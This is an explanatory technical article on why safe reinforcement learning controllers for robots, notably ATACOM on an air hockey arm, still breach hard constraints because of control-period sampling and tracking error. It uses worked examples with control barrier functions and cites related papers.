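# Why safe reinforcement learning controllers with accurate models still break constraints: control discretisation and tracking error

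## What lies between a learned policy and the motion of the machine?

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to play air hockey under hard limits on its joints and on where its mallet could go, using an accurate model of the arm. The arm still broke at least one limit in 0.1% of episodes, mainly because the controller updated its commands only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow those commands exactly.

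Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a machine or a simulation of it, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its expected total reward. The result is a policy, a function that takes the state of the machine (joint angles, velocities, perhaps the position of a puck) and returns an action or a probability distribution over actions. In robotics, this function is usually a neural network. A constraint is a condition that the state must meet, however much reward a breach would bring. Engineers write it as h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the state x. For a cart rolling towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The states that meet every constraint form the safe set.

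### Limits on the average and limits at every instant

Researchers use the phrase "safe reinforcement learning" for two rather different promises. The more popular one limits an expected total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as a constrained Markov decision process. Each step of an episode carries a cost c between 0 and 1, and the policy has to earn as much reward as possible while the expected sum of costs stays below a threshold ξ:

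E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so existing training methods need little change.

Suppose a step that breaches a constraint has a cost of 1, any other step has a cost of 0, and the threshold on expected cost is 0.01. If 0.1% of the air hockey arm's episodes contain one such breach and the rest contain none, its expected cost is at most 0.001, a tenth of the threshold, so the arm counts as safe by this measure.

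The stricter form of constraint requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ to hold with probability 1 at every step. Liu and colleagues work with limits on every step and want them to hold during training too, whereas methods for the constrained Markov decision process often breach the limits during learning and guarantee only a safe final policy. The discussion here concerns only hard limits. A joint can break a gearbox the first time it strikes its end stop, even if the average over the other 999 episodes is good. Sampling and tracking errors are also mostly small, so they can breach a hard limit while having a negligible effect on a budget averaged over episodes.

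Even the strict version constrains the machine only when the policy acts, because that is what "every step" means. At 50 Hz (50 times a second), the steps are 20 milliseconds apart, and the formula places no condition on the machine between them, when it could still hit the end stop.

### The control stack

Several layers of software sit between the policy network's output and the motor current, and the lower layers usually run much faster than the upper ones. The policy, at the top, often runs at 40 to 100 Hz on robot arms and legged robots, and it outputs a desired position or velocity for each joint more often than a torque.

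The next component is the safety filter, if there is one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) places it between the controller and the machine, where it takes the current state and the desired command and returns the safe command closest to the desired one. The filter works the same way however the desired command was produced, so a human can take the policy's place. In May 2016 a related automatic system pulled an F-16 out of a dive after its pilot had passed out. That system switched to a fixed recovery manoeuvre instead of making the smallest possible change to the command, so it is a shield in the broad sense (any component that checks an action and replaces or restricts it).

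Controllers apply the filter at different points, and the choice matters. The air hockey controller computes its safe action at the policy's own rate of 50 Hz, before any interpolation. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter at a lower level, after converting the policy's joint positions into torques. On a Kinova Gen3 arm, the filter runs at 1,000 Hz and the policy at 100 Hz. On a Unitree H1 humanoid, one pass through the whole pipeline took about 0.35 ms, less than 15% of the time available.

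The control period, T, is the time between two updates of a command, and its inverse is the control frequency. The simplest way to fill that period is a zero-order hold, which keeps the last command unchanged until the next one arrives. For example, in *HALO* (2026), a paper on humanoids that collaborate with people, a coordinating policy issues motion commands at 2 Hz, and a faster controller tracks each unchanged command for 500 ms. A humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s would travel 25 cm in that time.

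A trajectory interpolator fills the period with a path instead. The simulator in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) offers linear or quadratic interpolation when the policy commands positions alone, and quintic curves when it supplies velocity and acceleration too. A smoother formula is not always the better choice. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a real air hockey arm with plain linear interpolation from 50 Hz up to 1,000 Hz. The arm cannot reproduce the resulting path exactly, but higher-order curves often bring spikes, which are worse. (That arm also had a "small safety layer", which caught wrong or skipped commands and could not enforce any of the constraints under study. The word "safety" in a description of robot software needs some care.)

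The first joint of the arm in the air hockey challenge may turn at up to 1.483 radians per second, so it can move up to 1.7° even in a control period of only 20 ms.

Below the interpolator sits the tracking controller, which turns the desired position into torque. The usual law is proportional-derivative, or PD, control:

τ = Kp (q_des − q) − Kd dq/dt

where τ is the torque, q_des the desired joint position, q the actual one, and Kp and Kd are the stiffness and damping. With the joint at rest, this law yields a torque only if there is a gap between the desired and the actual position, so some tracking error comes with the design unless an extra term supplies the missing torque. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes such a loop, with the extra term, on a Franka FR3 arm; the software also caps the torque and the speed at which it may change. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026)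 the PD loop ran at 200 Hz in simulation and at 8,000 Hz on the robot, which means that the policy learned on top of one tracking controller and then worked on top of a much faster one.

The motors and their electronics come last, and feedback there can be even faster. *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025) describes a policy that commands torques directly at 200 Hz. When nothing corrected the torque between evaluations of the network, the robot vibrated too much for the policy to be used on hardware. A linear approximation of the policy, recomputed at each evaluation, fixed this by correcting the torque at 40,000 Hz between evaluations.

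These are the rates in the systems above, with the number of fast updates that fall within one slow command:

| System | Slow command | Control period | Fast loop | Fast updates per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated humanoid, *HALO* | 2 Hz | 500 ms | 50 Hz | 25 |
| Unitree H1 humanoid, Muraccioli and colleagues | 40 Hz | 25 ms | 400 Hz | 10 |
| Air hockey arm, Liu and colleagues | 50 Hz | 20 ms | 1,000 Hz | 20 |
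| Franka FR3 arm, *Tune to Learn* | 50 Hz | 20 ms | 1,000 Hz | 20 |
| Bicycle robot, *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* | 50 Hz | 20 ms | 8,000 Hz | 160 |
| Kinova Gen3 arm, Muraccioli and colleagues | 100 Hz | 10 ms | 1,000 Hz | 10 |
| Torque policy, *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* | 200 Hz | 5 ms | 40,000 Hz | 200 |

### The barrier condition

A safety filter needs a rule for which commands to let through. A popular one uses a control barrier function, or CBF. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state it for machines whose motion has the form

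dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) u

where u is the command, f describes what the machine does without one, and g describes how the command acts on it. The function h then changes at a rate that depends on u, and the condition is

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x) u) ≥ −α(h(x))

with α any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. If at every state some available command satisfies this, h is a control barrier function.

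At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so the condition there reads dh/dt ≥ 0: h may not fall any further. This much goes back to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. Inside the set h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. (Some earlier versions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would forbid a robot ever to move closer to a wall.) With the common choice α(h) = αh, where α is now just a positive number, the condition implies

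h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

and the right-hand side never reaches zero. Take a cart 1 m from a wall and α = 2 per second. The cart may approach at 2 m/s now, at 1 m/s once it is half a metre away, and at 0.2 m/s when 10 cm remain. After one second it is still at least 13.5 cm from the wall.

Ames and colleagues also point out that the same condition brings the machine back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the safe set. Outside the set, h is negative, which makes the right-hand side of the condition positive, so h has to rise. All of this assumes that the condition holds at every moment, which a computer that evaluates it once per control period cannot ensure.

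To choose among the permitted commands, the filter takes the one nearest to what the policy wanted. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the compact form:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the available commands u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x) u) ≥ −α h(x)

where u_nom is the policy's command. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared distance to minimise and constraints that are linear in the unknown, and computers solve small ones very quickly. For the cart the answer is almost trivial. At 10 cm from the wall a command of 0.15 m/s passes unchanged, and a command of 1 m/s comes out as 0.2 m/s.

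The air hockey controller reshapes the space of actions, without using a quadratic program, so that every action the policy can pick respects the limits in continuous time. But Liu and colleagues show that setting h to minus their constraint function leads to nearly the same formula, so most of what holds for one approach also holds for the other.

### Relative degree

A condition on dh/dt is useful only if the command appears in dh/dt. The relative degree is the number of times one has to differentiate h with respect to time until the command appears.

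The cart is at distance d from the wall and moves towards it at speed v, with h = d. If the command u is the speed itself, then dh/dt = −u, and the relative degree is one. If the command is an acceleration, then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain u. Differentiating again gives −u, so the relative degree is two. For the acceleration-controlled cart, the plain condition is −v ≥ −αd, which depends only on the present state, so the filter's next command cannot affect whether it holds.

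The usual way out is to turn that statement into a barrier of its own. Define h₁ = αd − v, start with h₁ ≥ 0, and apply the condition to h₁. With the same α both times, this works out as

u ≤ α²d − 2αv

With α = 2, a cart 1 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s may hold its speed but not increase it. At 1.5 m/s and the same distance, it must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. Muraccioli and colleagues use this type of rule for joint positions and the distance between two parts of the robot. Their joint velocity limits need only the plain condition, because acceleration changes velocity directly.

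Relative degree therefore depends on the command as well as on the constraint. The same joint limit has degree one for the air hockey policy, which commands joint velocities, and degree two for a filter that works in accelerations. Treating velocity as the command makes the mathematics easier, but it assumes that the joints reach the commanded velocity immediately. Motors produce torque, so the tracking controller needs time to bring the joints to that velocity.

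### Four sources of violation

A wrong model is the most familiar cause. The filter uses f and g in its calculation, so if these are wrong, it can let through a command it should have changed. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the official description of their humanoid differed from the real robot by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its body mass. In the air hockey simulation, controllers that overestimated the arm's top speed generally broke more limits than those that underestimated it, because they issued commands the arm could not carry out.

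At other times no feasible safe action exists. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It still meets the constraint because it has not hit anything, but stopping in time would take about 167 times the acceleration of gravity. (They reserve the term "safe set" for the smaller set of states from which a given controller can avoid a breach indefinitely.) The cart can face the same problem if its brakes manage at most 1 m/s². At 1.5 m/s it needs 1.125 m to stop but has only 1 m, so it will crash, and the quadratic program has no solution. At 1.4 m/s it could stop in 0.98 m, but the program with α = 2 still has no solution because it requires braking at 1.6 m/s². *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts of this kind between safety conditions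 and actuator limits. Several constraints together can also rule out every safe action. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a simulated robot among ten moving obstacles, each able to match its top speed, reached its target without a collision in only 90% of runs, although it knew the obstacles' velocities exactly.

Sampling causes violations even when the model is perfect and a feasible action is available. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that the filter certifies a command for the first instant of the control period, but the machine keeps executing it until the period ends. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the researchers behind the air hockey controller, acknowledges that their theory holds only in continuous time and that violations on a digital controller can become arbitrarily small but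 not zero.

The remaining source of constraint violations is imperfect tracking, where the command is safe but the machine does something slightly different. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) reports bench measurements of an xArm5 robot arm that receives commands at 100 Hz. The arm lagged by 15 ms and strayed by up to 0.11° from the commanded joint angles. In another control mode, the lag was 65 to 95 ms and the error was about 0.75°. The error therefore depends on the tracking software as well as the mechanics.

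This section covers violations caused by sampling and imperfect tracking. An engineer can correct the model's mass by weighing the robot again, or redesign a constraint that leaves the controller no safe action, but a digital controller always acts at intervals and a real motor never follows its command perfectly. A residual violation is a constraint breach that remains even though the controller's model of the machine is accurate.

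## Why did a robot with an accurate model still break its limits?

The air hockey arm learned using a method called ATACOM, for Acting on the TAngent space of the COnstraint Manifold. Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2021) presented the first version in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* and tested it only in simulation. In 2024 Liu and colleagues reformulated the method, proved what it guarantees under disturbances and used it to train the real arm. They also measured the violations that remained and named the likely causes. The journal version of the 2024 work appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025.

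ATACOM reshapes the action space instead of correcting commands afterwards, so even the random actions of early training produce safe motion. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore be used with it, without any information about the limits.

### From limits to a surface

ATACOM first turns each inequality into an equality. It gives each limit h(x) ≥ 0 a slack variable μ ≥ 0, an extra number that stands for the room left, and requires

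μ − h(x) = 0

For the cart in the previous section, h is the distance d to the wall, so the equation is μ = d, a straight line in the plane of d and μ. With more variables, the equation describes a smooth curved surface called a manifold. The air hockey arm has 7 joint angles and 21 limits, so its surface is 7-dimensional and lies in a 28-dimensional space. Because μ cannot be negative, every point on the surface is a safe state.

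The slack variable is fictitious, so the designer may choose how it moves. Liu and colleagues use

dμ/dt = α(μ) u_μ

where u_μ is an equally fictitious command, with upper and lower bounds, and α is the same kind of function as in the barrier condition, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The smaller μ gets, the more slowly it can change, so it never reaches zero in finite time. As long as the machine stays on the surface h equals μ, and h cannot reach zero either. (The 2021 version wrote the slack as ½μ², which cannot be negative whatever μ does. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but the newer one is easier to analyse.)

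To stay on the surface the machine has to move along it, so ATACOM offers the policy only tangent directions, meaning combinations of real motion and slack motion that leave μ − h unchanged. The cart has just one such direction, in which d and μ shrink or grow together. If the policy outputs an action a, the cart's speed towards the wall becomes

u = a · α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²)

When the cart is far from the wall, α(μ) is large and the fraction is close to 1, so the cart moves almost exactly as the policy specifies. As the cart nears the wall, the fraction falls towards zero and nearly all of the action goes into the fictitious variable.

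How soon the slowdown begins depends on α. Liu and colleagues compare a linear form, βμ, with an exponential one, e^(βμ) − 1, where β sets the steepness. For a constant action of 1 m/s, the cart approaches the wall at these speeds:

| Distance to the wall | Linear, β = 0.3 | Exponential, β = 2 | Exponential, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.29 m/s | 0.99 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 50 cm | 0.15 m/s | 0.86 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
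| 10 cm | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 0.86 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.003 m/s | 0.02 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

A simulated point robot had to get round a circular obstacle under several of these settings, with 25 training runs for each. It never hit the obstacle. The robot learned better with steeper functions, and with the linear form at β = 0.3 it moved too cautiously to reach its target in the time allowed.

Despite this apparent advantage of a large β, Liu and colleagues warn that a higher β needs a higher control frequency. A steeper function bends the surface more sharply, so the correct direction changes more within one control period. The robot in this test received a new command 100 times a second. When the cart is 10 cm from the wall, it covers 17 mm in a 20 ms period with β = 10, compared with about 4 mm with β = 2. For the air hockey arm, at 50 Hz, Liu and colleagues used the exponential form with β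 = 2.

An arm with seven joints has seven independent tangent directions, which can be chosen in infinitely many ways. Standard numerical routines may pick quite different sets at two neighbouring states, so the same action could move the arm one way now and another way a moment later. Liu and colleagues avoid this by rotating each set to line up as closely as possible with the arm's joints. The third number in the policy's output, for example, then always roughly corresponds to turning the third joint.

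### The control law

Moving along the tangent is enough only for a machine that stands still without a command and never leaves the surface. The full law has two more terms. Write c = μ − h(x) for the distance from the surface in terms of room left. Then

(u, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + B a

Here u is the command to the machine and a is the policy's action. The number ψ is the rate at which h would fall if the machine received no command. J describes how the two commands change c, and its pseudoinverse J⁺ gives the smallest pair of commands with a given effect on c. The columns of B are the tangent directions, which have no effect on c, so J B = 0.

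The first term, −J⁺ψ, compensates for drift. Suppose the wall moves towards the cart at 0.5 m/s. At a distance of 1 m, with the exponential function and β = 2, this term makes the cart retreat at only about 1 cm/s, because letting the slack shrink takes a smaller control input than retreating. The retreat speeds up to 48 cm/s at 10 cm and to the full 50 cm/s at the wall. Liu and colleagues also clip the drift, so that the controller does not compensate for drift that increases the distance. Without clipping, a robot that had just dodged a moving obstacle went on to follow it.

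The second term, −λJ⁺c, is the contraction term. It pulls the state back to the surface at a rate set by the gain λ. If the cart is 5 mm past the wall and λ is 10 per second, the cart backs away at 5 cm/s.

Sampling is one reason why the control law needs the contraction term. Robohub illustrates tangent motion with a point that stays on a sphere as long as its velocity is tangent to the surface. But the tangent changes as the point moves, and a digital controller updates the velocity only once per period. On a sphere with a radius of 1 m, a point that moves at 1 m/s and updates its direction every 20 ms is 0.2 mm above the surface after the first period. After one second, these errors add up to 1 cm. A contraction term with λ = 10 would hold the gap at about 1 mm but never close it.

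The 2021 arm was in the same situation as that point, because one of its constraints required the mallet to stay exactly at table height and the controller had to correct it continually. The 2024 arm instead has an upper and a lower limit on the mallet's height. Its controller also sets μ equal to h at every step, so c is zero wherever the arm is safe, and the contraction term acts only once a limit is broken or is within a tiny numerical tolerance of being broken.

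The last term, B a, is the tangential motion that the policy controls. It produces almost all of the motion in the air hockey simulation. Liu and colleagues model the arm's joints as turning at exactly the commanded velocity, so the model has no drift, and the other two terms are zero while all 21 limits hold.

### What the proofs cover

If one substitutes the control law into the equation of motion, everything cancels except

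dc/dt = −λc

A machine that starts on the surface stays there, and one that starts near it returns. This requires an exact model and a machine that can carry out the command. The machine also cannot touch more limits at once than it has commands, so the arm can touch at most seven.

Real machines do not match their models, so Liu and colleagues add an error ε to the equation of motion:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) u + ε, with ‖ε‖ < ω

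The bound ω covers everything the model leaves out, from a gust of wind to a joint that turns slightly faster than its command. Let η be the largest effect that a unit of error can have on the rate of change of the constraints. The contraction term then shrinks c at a rate of λ‖c‖, while the error can enlarge it at a rate of at most ηω. Contraction wins whenever ‖c‖ is greater than ηω/λ, so the state ends up within that distance of the surface, and

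violation ≤ η ω / λ

The maximum violation is the largest disturbance divided by the gain λ. If the cart can move up to 5 cm/s faster than its command and λ is 10 per second, it can end up at most 5 mm past the wall.

Raising λ can make the formula's bound as small as one likes, but the bound holds only if the correction starts immediately. At 50 Hz, a cart at the wall can drift at 5 cm/s for 20 ms before the controller responds, which takes it 1 mm past the wall whatever the value of λ. With λ = 100 the bound would be 0.5 mm, and the sampled controller would exceed it. Liu and colleagues give no value of ω for their arm either, so the theorem explains why the arm's violations should be small but does not predict their size or frequency.

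They also tested disturbances directly, on a simulated quadrotor that followed a target between walls while random noise pushed it about. ATACOM was safer than a barrier filter that solves a quadratic program. They attribute this to ATACOM adjusting the action throughout the approach to the boundary, whereas the quadratic program changes it only when a condition fails. In the cart example, the filter with α = 2 per second passes a command of 1 m/s unchanged until the cart is 50 cm from the wall. By then, ATACOM with β = 2 has already slowed the cart to 0.86 m/s.

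The part of the theory closest to a digital controller concerns random actions. During training the policy draws a new action at every step, so the command jumps, whereas the main theorem assumes a command without jumps. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the robot as a system that switches to a new rule at each draw and keeps that rule until the next. The guarantee still holds as long as the draws do not come arbitrarily close together, a condition that drawing at 50 Hz meets.

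The proof allows for a policy that acts at intervals, but it holds only the policy's action a constant between draws. The tangent directions B and the correction term still follow the state continuously. On the arm, the computer evaluates the whole law once every 20 ms and sends the resulting joint velocities to the interpolator, so the direction is exactly tangent at the start of each period and slightly out of date for the rest of it.

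### Seven versions of the arm's top speed

The simulated arm is a KUKA iiwa14 with seven joints. Its policy receives 33 numbers, including the joint angles and velocities and the puck's position and speed, and outputs a velocity for each joint 50 times a second. A low-pass filter smooths the output by mixing 30% of each new action with 70% of the previous one. The interpolator and the tracking controller below it run 1,000 times a second.

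Of the 21 limits, 14 are the upper and lower ends of the seven joint ranges. Five keep the mallet within bounds: two for its height, two for the sides of the table and one for the end nearest the robot. The last two keep the wrist and the elbow above the table.

To test the effect of a wrong model, Liu and colleagues set the top joint speed that ATACOM assumed to 50%, 80%, 90%, 100%, 110%, 120% or 150% of the true value. For each setting, they trained five policies with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that encourages some randomness in a policy's actions. Each run lasted 3 million steps, or nearly 17 hours of motion at 50 Hz.

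The arms with an overestimated top speed generally broke more limits. ATACOM would compute a safe set of joint velocities, some of them higher than the joints could reach, and the tracking controller would cut those down to the true maximum. Slowing a joint this way could be dangerous because a tangent direction is safe only if the joint velocities stay in proportion, and truncation changes the proportions.

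Suppose one joint moves the mallet towards the table's edge at 1.4 m/s for every radian per second it turns, and another moves it away at 1 m/s for every radian per second. With the mallet at the edge, ATACOM might command 1 radian per second from the first joint and 1.4 from the second, so that the two motions cancel and the mallet slides along the edge. If neither joint can exceed 1 radian per second, the tracking controller cuts the second command to 1. The mallet then moves outwards at 0.4 m/s and is 8 mm over the edge after one control period. Slowing both joints by the same factor would have kept the mallet on the edge.

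When the model underestimates the arm's top speed, this problem never arises, because the arm can follow every command it receives. However, the arm performs worse. As the assumed speed rose, the puck travelled faster and the arm scored more often and in fewer steps, so a designer who looked only at the score would choose the model that overstates what the arm can do.

Speed also makes the other errors larger, even if the model is accurate. An arm that moves twice as fast covers twice the distance before its next command. If it lags behind its commands by a fixed time, the gap between its commanded and actual positions doubles too.

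### The remaining 0.1%

The 0.1% violation rate comes from the runs with the correct top speed. Liu and colleagues attribute it mainly to sampling and tracking error, although they ran no test to separate the two. The rate is the share of training episodes in which the arm broke at least one limit, including the early episodes, when the policy had learned very little. It does not measure severity, so a mallet a tenth of a millimetre too low counts the same as one pressed into the table.

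Here too, the model was accurate only in a narrow sense. It had the right maximum velocity, but it treated velocity as the command and so left out inertia, torque and the tracking controller. One could therefore call the tracking part of the 0.1% a modelling error, and ATACOM might have compensated for some of it if it had a complete model of the motors and their controller. In practice, designers rely on the fast loop to make the simplification nearly true.

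The 2021 version is close to the opposite case, because Liu, Tateo and colleagues computed the joint torques from a perfect model of the dynamics to exclude violations due to tracking error. They still expected some violations at every time step because of sampling, so they added the correction term. In their tests, a shorter simulation step made the violations smaller. In the simplest task, a point had to stay on a circle of radius 1 while its acceleration was controlled directly, without a tracking controller. The largest constraint errors were a few hundredths. However, the software capped the point's acceleration, which can distort a tangent command just as truncation does, so these errors may not come from sampling alone.

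If sampling contributes to the 0.1%, it should affect some limits more than others. The distance to a joint limit changes by the same amount for every degree the joint turns, so the tangent direction stays the same throughout the control period. With β = 2, a joint close to its limit also uses up no more than about 4% of the remaining distance in 20 ms, so it cannot overshoot if it follows its commands. But the height of the mallet depends on several angles through sines and cosines, so a combination of joint velocities that keeps it level now will not keep it level 20 ms later. Breaches from sampling should therefore involve the mallet, the wrist and the elbow more than the ends of the joint ranges. Liu and colleagues do not break the rate down by constraint.

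### Training on the real table

The trained policy scored with 87% of its shots in simulation but 12% on the real robot. Scoring requires the mallet to hit the puck in a precise direction, so small differences between simulation and the real robot in how the arm tracked its commands and how the puck slid were enough to spoil the shot. The real table's air flow was also uneven, and the puck drifted more on the right side than on the left.

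Training from scratch on the real arm would have taken more than 100 hours, so Liu and colleagues continued from the simulated policy. They first ran it for 100 episodes without changing it, and used the data to retrain only the value function, the part of the learning algorithm that predicts future reward. The predictions from simulation were so far off that using them directly would have quickly ruined the policy. They then trained the policy and value function together for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each shot.

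After 500 episodes the policy was worse than at the start. By the end it scored on 71% of its shots, and the average puck speed was 0.97 m/s, the same as before training. A conventional planning method on the same arm scored on 30% of its shots, with an average puck speed of 1.23 m/s. The maximum constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero.

The mismatch prevented most of the arm's goals but barely affected how well it stayed within its limits, because scoring needs more precision. A slightly wrong velocity at impact sends the puck past the goal, but the same error breaks a limit only if the arm is already close to it. The safety layer also starts again from the measured joint angles every 20 ms, while the arm can't correct a shot after hitting the puck.

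The real result doesn't show an improvement on the simulated 0.1%, because it is the size of the worst violation, while the 0.1% is the share of episodes with any violation. The evaluations during training covered six rounds of 100 episodes, and an arm that broke a limit in exactly 0.1% of episodes would have a 55% chance of completing all 600 without a breach. The real arm also hit the puck more gently than the planner did, and faster play reduced safety in simulation. The experiment does show that a random, changing policy can train for a day on an expensive robot without any serious breach, which is a considerable achievement.

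### Later versions

Liu and colleagues list first among the method's limitations that it is derived in continuous time and so requires a high control frequency. They leave an extension to discrete time for future work. They also note that the method accounts only for the current step, so moving obstacles can still surround the robot.

Follow-up papers have mostly worked on problems other than timing. Günster (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-written constraints with learned ones that predict future violations, but kept the three-term law. Magliano, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Quadruped Robot Locomotion*, applied ATACOM to a simulated four-legged robot, changed the error correction, and warned that the guarantees hold only if the model represents the dynamics accurately. *Safe and Generalizable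 Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) builds the same surface from slack variables for teams of robots. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) puts ATACOM underneath a large general-purpose robot model. It comes closest to the timing problem, noting that the constraints depend on the robot's state, which may change faster than new actions arrive.

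The most direct successor to ATACOM is ATACOM-DC, from *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026). ATACOM scales every action by the same fraction, whether it moves the machine toward the limit or away from it. When the cart is 10 cm from the wall, an action of 1 m/s away from the wall therefore moves it at only 0.22 m/s. ATACOM-DC checks each constraint and ignores it unless the action would bring the machine closer to that limit, so the machine can retreat at full speed.

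Over 15 training runs per task, the new version learned faster than the original. Except early in training, its violations were close to zero and generally lower than the original's or about the same. On the simulated KUKA arm, it also learned to hit the puck harder and more accurately. Magliano and colleagues report that the faster motion there may cause small violations, because the model still includes neither the torques nor the low-level controller. They derive their controller in continuous time, as the original does, and claim the original guarantees only for a perfect model.

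## What goes wrong between two control updates?

Even if the model is exact and the machine carries out every command perfectly, the result differs from what a continuous-time control law would produce, because the controller holds each command for a control period T. This difference is called the discretisation error.

This error causes three problems. A barrier condition that holds at one update can fail before the next. Errors too small to matter in one update period can add up over many. A controller that checks the state only at its updates can also miss a breach that begins and ends between them. In *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) expect the effects to be worst when update periods are long, dynamics are fast and barrier functions are steep.

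### A condition that expires

Take the cart that accepts speed commands, at distance h from a wall. The policy wants to drive into the wall, so the filter lets the cart approach at the highest permitted speed, αh. A sampled controller holds that speed for the whole period, so the cart travels αhT and the next distance is

h_next = (1 − αT) h

The cart breaks the barrier condition immediately after every update, for any α and any T, because its speed stays fixed while the distance to the wall shrinks. Usually this does no harm. With α = 2 per second and T = 0.02 s, the distance at the end of each period is 96% of what it was at the start. A cart that starts 1 m away is 13.0 cm from the wall after one second, compared with 13.5 cm under the continuous law.

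With α = 60 per second, a cart 10 cm from the wall may approach at 6 m/s. It reaches the wall after 16.7 ms, but the command lasts another 3.3 ms, so the cart ends up 2 cm past the wall. If the wall is only a line on the floor, the filter then sends the cart back. These are the distances after the next three updates at 50 Hz, from a start at 10 cm:

| α (per second) | αT | First update | Second update | Third update |
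|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 9.6 cm | 9.2 cm | 8.8 cm |
| 50 | 1 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 60 | 1.2 | −2 cm | 0.4 cm | −0.08 cm |
| 110 | 2.2 | −12 cm | 14.4 cm | −17.3 cm |

The cart stays on the safe side as long as αT is at most 1. If αT is between 1 and 2, the cart moves back and forth across the line in shrinking steps. If αT is above 2, the steps grow. At 1,000 Hz, even α = 60 gives αT = 0.06, so the cart never crosses the line.

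The same limit appears in Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, who trained a humanoid to climb stairs with a barrier filter that corrected its actions during training only. Their filter uses the continuous-time formula, but a simulator advances in steps. They therefore prove, for a robot that accepts velocity commands, that after k steps

h ≥ (1 − αT)ᵏ h(0) − μ / (αT)

provided that αT is no more than 1. Here μ is the largest error in one step that comes from treating h as a straight line. For the cart h really is a straight line, so μ is zero and only the first term remains. Yang and colleagues consider the continuous-time tools safe to use when the step is small enough, typically 0.01 s or less. At 0.01 s, the condition on αT still caps α at 100 per second.

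A robot that accepts acceleration commands has less time. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) derives a maximum period for a robot that must stay on one side of a straight line between itself and an obstacle. The barrier has relative degree two, so it needs two gains. If both equal λ, the formula reduces to

T ≤ 0.618 / λ

compared with 1/α for the cart with speed commands. For λ = 2 per second this allows 309 ms, and for λ = 60 only 10.3 ms. Below the limit the constraint holds throughout the period, provided that the line and the robot's acceleration stay fixed during it and the obstacle keeps a constant velocity. Sampling therefore does not make a breach inevitable. With a straight boundary and moderate gains, 50 Hz is plenty.

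### Errors that add up

Curved boundaries are harder, as with the point that drifted off the sphere in the previous section. We can calculate its drift exactly using just a circle.

Let the point start on a circle with a radius of 1 m and move at speed v, taking a new tangent direction at each update. The step vT is at right angles to the radius r, so by Pythagoras

r_next² = r² + v²T²

At v = 1 m/s and 50 Hz, each period adds 0.0004 to r². After one second, r² is 1.02 and the drift is 1 cm, the same as on the sphere. At 1,000 Hz, r² is 1.001 and the drift is 0.5 mm.

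The error in a single period grows with the square of T. Updating 20 times as often makes each error 400 times smaller but produces 20 times as many of them, so the total falls by a factor of 20. Simulations of linked bodies have the same well-known problem. *A numerical method for suspensions of articulated bodies in viscous flows* (2021) simulated a shell of 42 small bodies joined by 60 links and found that the constraint error after one step also shrank with the square of the step size. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025) calls such drift inevitable unless the numerical method satisfies every constraint exactly at each step.

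Simulators pull the bodies back into place, and ATACOM does the same with its contraction term. On the circle, this term adds an inward speed of λ times the current drift e, so that

e_next ≈ (1 − λT) e + v²T²/2

The first part is what remains of the old drift and the second is the new drift from this period. They balance at

e = v²T / (2λ)

This is the second term in Yang and colleagues' bound, with μ = v²T²/2 and λ in place of α. With λ = 10 per second, raising the control rate from 50 to 1,000 Hz reduces the settled drift from 1 mm to 0.05 mm.

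Increasing λ reduces the drift only within limits. At 50 Hz, λ = 50 removes all of the old drift in one period, leaving the 0.2 mm that the point drifts before the next update. A higher gain overcorrects, and once λT exceeds 2 (λ above 100 at 50 Hz), each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. With λ = 110, the point is almost 9 mm off the circle after half a second, compared with 5 mm with no correction.

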